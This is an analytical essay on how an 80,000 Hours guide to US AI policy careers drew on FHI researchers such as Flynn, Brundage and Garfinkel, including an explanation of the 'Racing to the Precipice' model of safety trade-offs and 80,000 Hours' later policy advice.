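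80,000 Hours has not adopted Bengio's position. On its 2026 page *What should you do next?*, it tells staff at these companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Its examples include OpenAI employees who stayed and challenged the company over its political activities, as well as people who left. One who left is Jade Leung, the former GovAI researcher, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Her career followed almost exactly the path the guide recommends, though in another country. A few years of policy work at a company can still be a good start for someone who is prepared to leave. But the guide's general rule of choosing the company when two jobs are similar is much harder to defend now than in 2019, when far fewer organisations outside the companies offered work on AI risk.

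### What replaced the guide

The old guide is still online, but a note at the top directs readers to 80,000 Hours' November 2025 article *The US AI policy landscape*. The newer article drops both estimates and focuses on where to work in US policy, with little on whether to do so. It advises readers to build career capital, work backwards from the issues they think most important, look for institutions with real power, prepare for brief periods when change is possible, and consider their own fit. It then compares the White House, federal agencies, Congress, state governments, and think tanks and advocacy groups.

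The biggest change is in how much time 80,000 Hours thinks people have. The guide recommended law degrees from Yale or Harvard and warned of slow career progress. The 2025 article advises anyone who expects the key decisions within three to five years to prefer a shorter master's degree, a fellowship or a job in Congress, where a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. 80,000 Hours still thinks some career capital is worth building unless a reader is very confident that AI will match human abilities by about 2027.

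"Policy windows" have largely replaced critical junctures. The idea is similar but easier to act on, because it has many past examples. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and biosecurity specialists very quickly became trusted advisers because of Covid-19. Anyone who started learning the subject only then would have been too late.

State governments are another addition. California passed a law in 2025 requiring large AI developers to publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risks. Work at state level is risky because Congress can override state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that year to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, but an executive order in December renewed the threat to state laws.

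80,000 Hours' later review, *AI policy in the US government*, written before the 2026 midterm elections, gives more weight to the risk of doing harm. It rates the risk of accidental harm as higher in government than in most other AI governance work, partly because bad policies are hard to reverse. An official might also tie AI safety to one political camp, or give the false impression that the risks are under control. The old guide listed four parts of the Defense Department among the agencies that might matter most. 80,000 Hours now says it has not recommended many jobs there because they could do harm.

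### From specialist to chief executive

In 2024 Bowerman succeeded Brenton Mayer, who had been interim chief executive of 80,000 Hours since late 2022. The selection committee considered three internal candidates and dozens of others. Wiblin wrote that the committee was particularly impressed by how Bowerman used evidence in difficult strategic decisions.

In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on helping the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks) go well. Bowerman helped to write the strategy document behind the public announcement and defended the decision on the forum. The organisation planned to stop writing new articles on subjects unrelated to AI safety, keep its older articles online, and raise the share of podcast episodes about AI from about 40 per cent to 80 per cent. When a reader upset by the change called it "some bet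 to make", he replied that every option involved a bet and that he might be wrong. The latest dated evidence that he is still chief executive is a copy of his forum profile from March 2026.

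## What the guide took from FHI and from elsewhere

Bowerman does not mention what FHI taught him about AI policy in his 80,000 Hours profile, a 2019 talk on climate change or his forum comments on 80,000 Hours' change of strategy, so one can only infer that his time there influenced the guide. That inference is reasonable for the guide's ideas about AI, many of which came from people at FHI, but much weaker for its advice about careers in Washington, which came mostly from people who had worked in Washington.

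Bowerman came closest to explaining himself in 2019, in the talk *Could climate change make Earth uninhabitable for humans?* When an interviewer asked him on stage how his views had changed, he replied that his views on climate change had stayed fairly stable and that he now considered AI more important, but he didn't say why. He also guessed that climate change contributed less to existential risk than AI or biological threats, a ranking he could have reached at either FHI or 80,000 Hours. When he defended 80,000 Hours' new focus on AI to a disappointed reader, he mentioned that he had come to effective altruism through global health.

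### The people he thanked

80,000 Hours lists the guide under Bowerman's name. In the first footnote, he thanks 19 people for conversations and comments on the article and another eight for conversations that helped shape it. The 19 are in alphabetical order except for Cody Fenwick, who comes last, so 80,000 Hours probably added him for the 2023 revision and left the other names as they were in 2019.

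At least eight of the 27 had worked at FHI. Bowerman certainly overlapped there with Flynn, Brundage and Cotton-Barratt. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn (2017) recalled arriving about two years earlier, which would be late 2015, on a three-week contract as an office manager. Dafoe joined in 2017, so he and Bowerman overlapped for at most a few months.

Bowerman's overlap with Ben Garfinkel and Jade Leung is less certain. Garfinkel graduated from Yale in 2016 and worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism before he moved to GovAI. Leung was at GovAI by 2018. Both commented on a draft of Flynn's essay in 2017, so they were in touch with FHI's strategy researchers around the time Bowerman left. Nick Beckstead had left FHI before Bowerman arrived, moving to Open Philanthropy in 2014, according to his page *About Me*. He and Bowerman wrote a report together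 that year.

Eight of the twelve people Flynn thanked for comments on his essay also appear in Bowerman's footnote. Three of the other four, Kathryn Mecrow, Tanya Singh and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, did administrative or operations work at FHI and had the jobs closest to Bowerman's. Bowerman seems to have consulted FHI's researchers for the guide rather than the people who did his kind of job.

The acknowledgements show whom he consulted around 2018, when he was already at 80,000 Hours. The best evidence that he was thinking about AI policy careers while still at FHI is in the earlier *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, in which Brundage thanked Bowerman, Flynn, Dafoe, Beckstead and others for feedback on earlier versions. 80,000 Hours had launched that guide by June 2017, when Bowerman was very probably still at FHI. The online text was edited later, so the thanks could in principle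 refer to a later draft, but the simplest reading is that he commented before the launch.

Flynn's essay adds to the evidence that operations staff at FHI could learn the subject. He told readers they could "pick up a huge amount through osmosis" there. He was describing his own experience and was recruiting for those jobs at the time. One of his reviewers warned against treating a junior operations post as a direct way into research.

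### The race model

The most important idea in the guide is the race to the bottom on safety, which FHI researchers had modelled mathematically. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

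Suppose the teams know one another's skill and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *d*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which would also be about its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. It will accept defeat as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − *d*, which means *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that keeps it from being overtaken, which is *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1.

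An enmity of 1 means that each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. At that enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.2 has a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to 60 per cent, and at an enmity of 0.2 the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that adding teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, so can giving teams more information about each other's abilities.

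Bowerman uses none of this mathematics. 80,000 Hours cites the paper, along with five other works on the coordination problem, in a footnote to the claim that policy had historically received less attention than technical work on AI safety. Two of the others, Dafoe's agenda and the paper on superintelligence policy by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, are by FHI researchers. Another was co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was FHI's senior academic manager when Open Philanthropy (2014) interviewed him. The note gives the policy paper's 2020 publication details, so somebody updated at least that entry after the guide first appeared.

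Bowerman credits the coordination argument to an unpublished paper by Michael Page, *Advanced AI as a global collective action problem*. Page had also commented on Flynn's essay and Brundage's guide. Since the paper is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell how much Bowerman took from it or how much Page drew on FHI's model.

The model helps explain the guide's brief suggestion that everyone could do well if the parties made credible promises in advance to share the benefits of AI broadly. In the model's terms, such a promise would lower *e*, because losing the race would harm a team less. The guide also includes a warning from the security scholar Ben Buchanan that a country has to convince its rival that it isn't racing, and that history is full of misperceptions. This warning is harder to reconcile with what Armstrong and his co-authors found about information. Officials would want rivals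 to trust each other's intentions, but evidence offered to build that trust might also reveal how close the race was. The guide does not discuss this difficulty.

### Garfinkel's critical junctures

Garfinkel's contribution is easier to identify, because Bowerman names him. Garfinkel suggested four ways in which AI might create critical junctures:

- Tensions over AI could help to cause a war that did irreversible harm to civilisation.
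- Countries might have one brief chance to build a better coordinated international order.
- AI could lock in particular political institutions, most worryingly a durable totalitarianism, when other outcomes had been possible.
- The winner of an AI race could gain disproportionate influence over later choices, such as how to begin settling space.

War and durable dictatorship are also among the dangers in Dafoe's research agenda, so the list fits what GovAI was studying. Bowerman puts the list in a footnote under the arguments against the career. As a historical warning that seemingly permanent changes may not last, he adds that the industrial revolution gave some Western countries a lead that lasted a couple of centuries and is now eroding.

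He uses the list to suggest that readers might concentrate on scenarios where artificial general intelligence arrives suddenly or unexpectedly, because critical junctures seem most plausible to him in those scenarios. He refers to Ord and Cotton-Barratt, both FHI researchers, for the general form of this reasoning. He adds that if very few people are working on a problem, they should coordinate rather than all prepare for the same sudden scenario.

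People around FHI were already discussing the contrast between gradual and sudden progress in 2017. Garfinkel gave it to Flynn as an example of a question that needed clarifying before anyone could say which policies would help. Bowerman may have met the idea then, but Garfinkel also commented on the guide and could just as easily have suggested it in 2018.

### What Flynn and Brundage had advised

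Brundage's guide covers AI policy careers in general. He estimated that less than 10 per cent of work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems, and much more with near-term matters such as driverless cars and drones. He thought the field had too few good proposals to promote, so he urged people with research experience to work on strategy and possible solutions, and others to build career capital. He expected that putting long-term policy into practice would not become especially critical for years, and he wasn't sure which part of government would be the best place to do it.

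He also told newcomers to read roughly three AI papers a week until they could talk competently with AI researchers, even if they could never write one themselves.

Flynn published his essay that September and was more pessimistic about what most people could do immediately. He thought the field was stuck because its main questions were so entangled and poorly defined that very few people could make progress on them. He called sorting them out "disentanglement research". He took Bostrom as the model of someone good at it and admitted that he himself had tried and failed to do it well. He thought the only good sign that someone had the talent was that they had already done it successfully.

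Flynn thought most practical policy work had to wait until that research advanced. Nobody could yet say whether a country should have a national AI laboratory or whether accidents involving AI should carry strict liability. He had only three or four recommendations for governments that he considered robust: fund safety research, commit to a principle of the common good, avoid arms races and, more tentatively, fund joint international research projects in neutral countries. Brundage commented that new projects of this kind might leak information and make the issue more political.

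Flynn therefore advised people with proven skill at disentanglement research, or with scarce expertise such as knowledge of Chinese politics, to contact FHI. He advised experienced managers to apply for operations jobs, and everyone else to gain skills and influence so that they could act quickly when the research was ready. He particularly recommended influential roles in the US federal government, "even with low probability but high expected value".

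Flynn's argument is very close to the central argument of Bowerman's guide, which appeared sixteen months later. Both accept a small chance of influence for the sake of a large possible benefit, and both send people to Washington. Since Flynn also commented on the guide, his essay is the most likely single source at FHI for the guide's overall recommendation, although Bowerman does not cite it. Bowerman explains how to get there in much more detail than Flynn, and the current version of the guide lists sixteen congressional committees that might matter.

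Flynn and Bowerman differed over how long to wait. Flynn didn't want to propose policies too soon because he worried that laws are hard to reverse and that an arms race is easier to start than to stop. Bowerman shared the worry about path dependence but wanted people in government who could spot a bad policy before it became hard to undo. He was also cautious, though less so than Flynn, and admitted that officials may struggle to tell whether an action will do good, except perhaps when they stop an obviously bad one.

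A commenter on Flynn's essay had already objected that if people who care about the long term wait, others will make the proposals and gain the influence. The commenter added that China's government and Washington's think tanks were already acting. Bowerman's position is closer to the commenter's, and it has held up better than Flynn's. Flynn's essay is now labelled as no longer endorsed.

Bowerman also narrowed the audience. Brundage had discussed the British civil service, the United Nations and the European Commission as well as Washington. A reader of 80,000 Hours' announcement of the new guide asked about the European Union. The reply was that work there would also be valuable, but that few if any of the very top AI companies were based in the EU apart from DeepMind, which would soon be outside it because of Brexit.

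### Washington, climate talks and 80,000 Hours' own contacts

Most of the guide's practical advice came from the officials and congressional staff Bowerman and his colleagues interviewed. FHI could not have supplied it because it had little experience of policy work in Washington. One government employee told them that appearing extroverted at a first meeting was key to building a network. Another contact said that people in government sometimes joke awkwardly to Yale law graduates that the graduates will probably be their bosses one day. Several people said that someone with a science background can end up responsible for unfamiliar technical issues because colleagues assume nobody else in the room knows more. Brundage had recommended some of the same fellowships, but his guide has little on how officials get promoted.

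The comparison between carbon emissions and ozone-depleting gases probably owes more to Bowerman's earlier career in climate science and policy. He uses it to ask whether countries could cooperate on AI. The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because the industries producing ozone-depleting gases were a smaller part of the world economy than those producing carbon dioxide, and switching to substitutes was far cheaper. An agreement on AI could be easier to reach than one on carbon dioxide, which almost everyone emits, because only a few companies or governments may be able to build the most advanced AI. But being ahead in AI may be so valuable that nobody wants to slow down.

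He suggests that AI might also be easier to coordinate on if its dangers looked likely to arrive sooner than the worst effects of climate change. His evidence is thin. A footnote compares projections that temperatures will peak late this century at the earliest with a median expert estimate of 122 years for automating all human jobs. Those figures don't show that AI's dangers would arrive sooner, though AI could become dangerous long before it could do every job.

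Historical comparisons came from international security as well as climate. Garfinkel pointed out that, on a broad definition, nearly all international security problems are coordination failures, and gave the world wars as the most striking examples. But Bowerman develops only the climate comparison at length, and he was well equipped to do so. In his 2019 talk he called a carbon tax a proven mechanism that was "somewhat politically infeasible", drawing the same distinction between a solution that works and one that governments will adopt.

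80,000 Hours could also have reached FHI's researchers without Bowerman. Its staff had helped Brundage with his guide, and he was the first guest on its podcast, in *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017). Wiblin and a colleague released an interview with Dafoe in May 2018, and *Owen Cotton-Barratt on why daring scientists should have to get liability insurance* came from the same series. MacAskill, whom FHI had recruited for its planned institute, co-founded 80,000 Hours. Flynn noted in September 2017 that 80,000 Hours was trying out a career coach who specialised in AI policy. The following month, 80,000 Hours listed Bowerman as Director of Special Projects, which suggests that he did not join mainly as its AI policy specialist.

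A different author could therefore have consulted most of the same people. Bowerman's years at FHI probably made those conversations easier and meant he already knew something about the subject, but the guide did not depend on his time there.

### The advice on operations careers

If Bowerman's own job at FHI had shaped his career advice, the clearest signs should be in what 80,000 Hours wrote about operations. Flynn had called operations work badly neglected and reported that FHI needed to fill four operations posts within a few months. 80,000 Hours took up the same theme in 2018, but Bowerman did not write the article. In *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism*, Todd and Duda (2018) argued that operations roles were among the most valuable in the movement and tried to correct misconceptions about them.

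80,000 Hours interviewed Tanya Singh, who worked in operations at FHI, for a podcast on the subject. She explained that good operations staff save time for people at the top of their field, make complex projects possible, let an organisation hire and grow faster, and prevent disasters that could shut it down. Bowerman could have spoken about this from experience, and he may have advised his colleagues informally. Later, as Director of Special Projects at 80,000 Hours, he ranked four areas of his work by the time they took, with operations last, after strategy, special projects and the job board.
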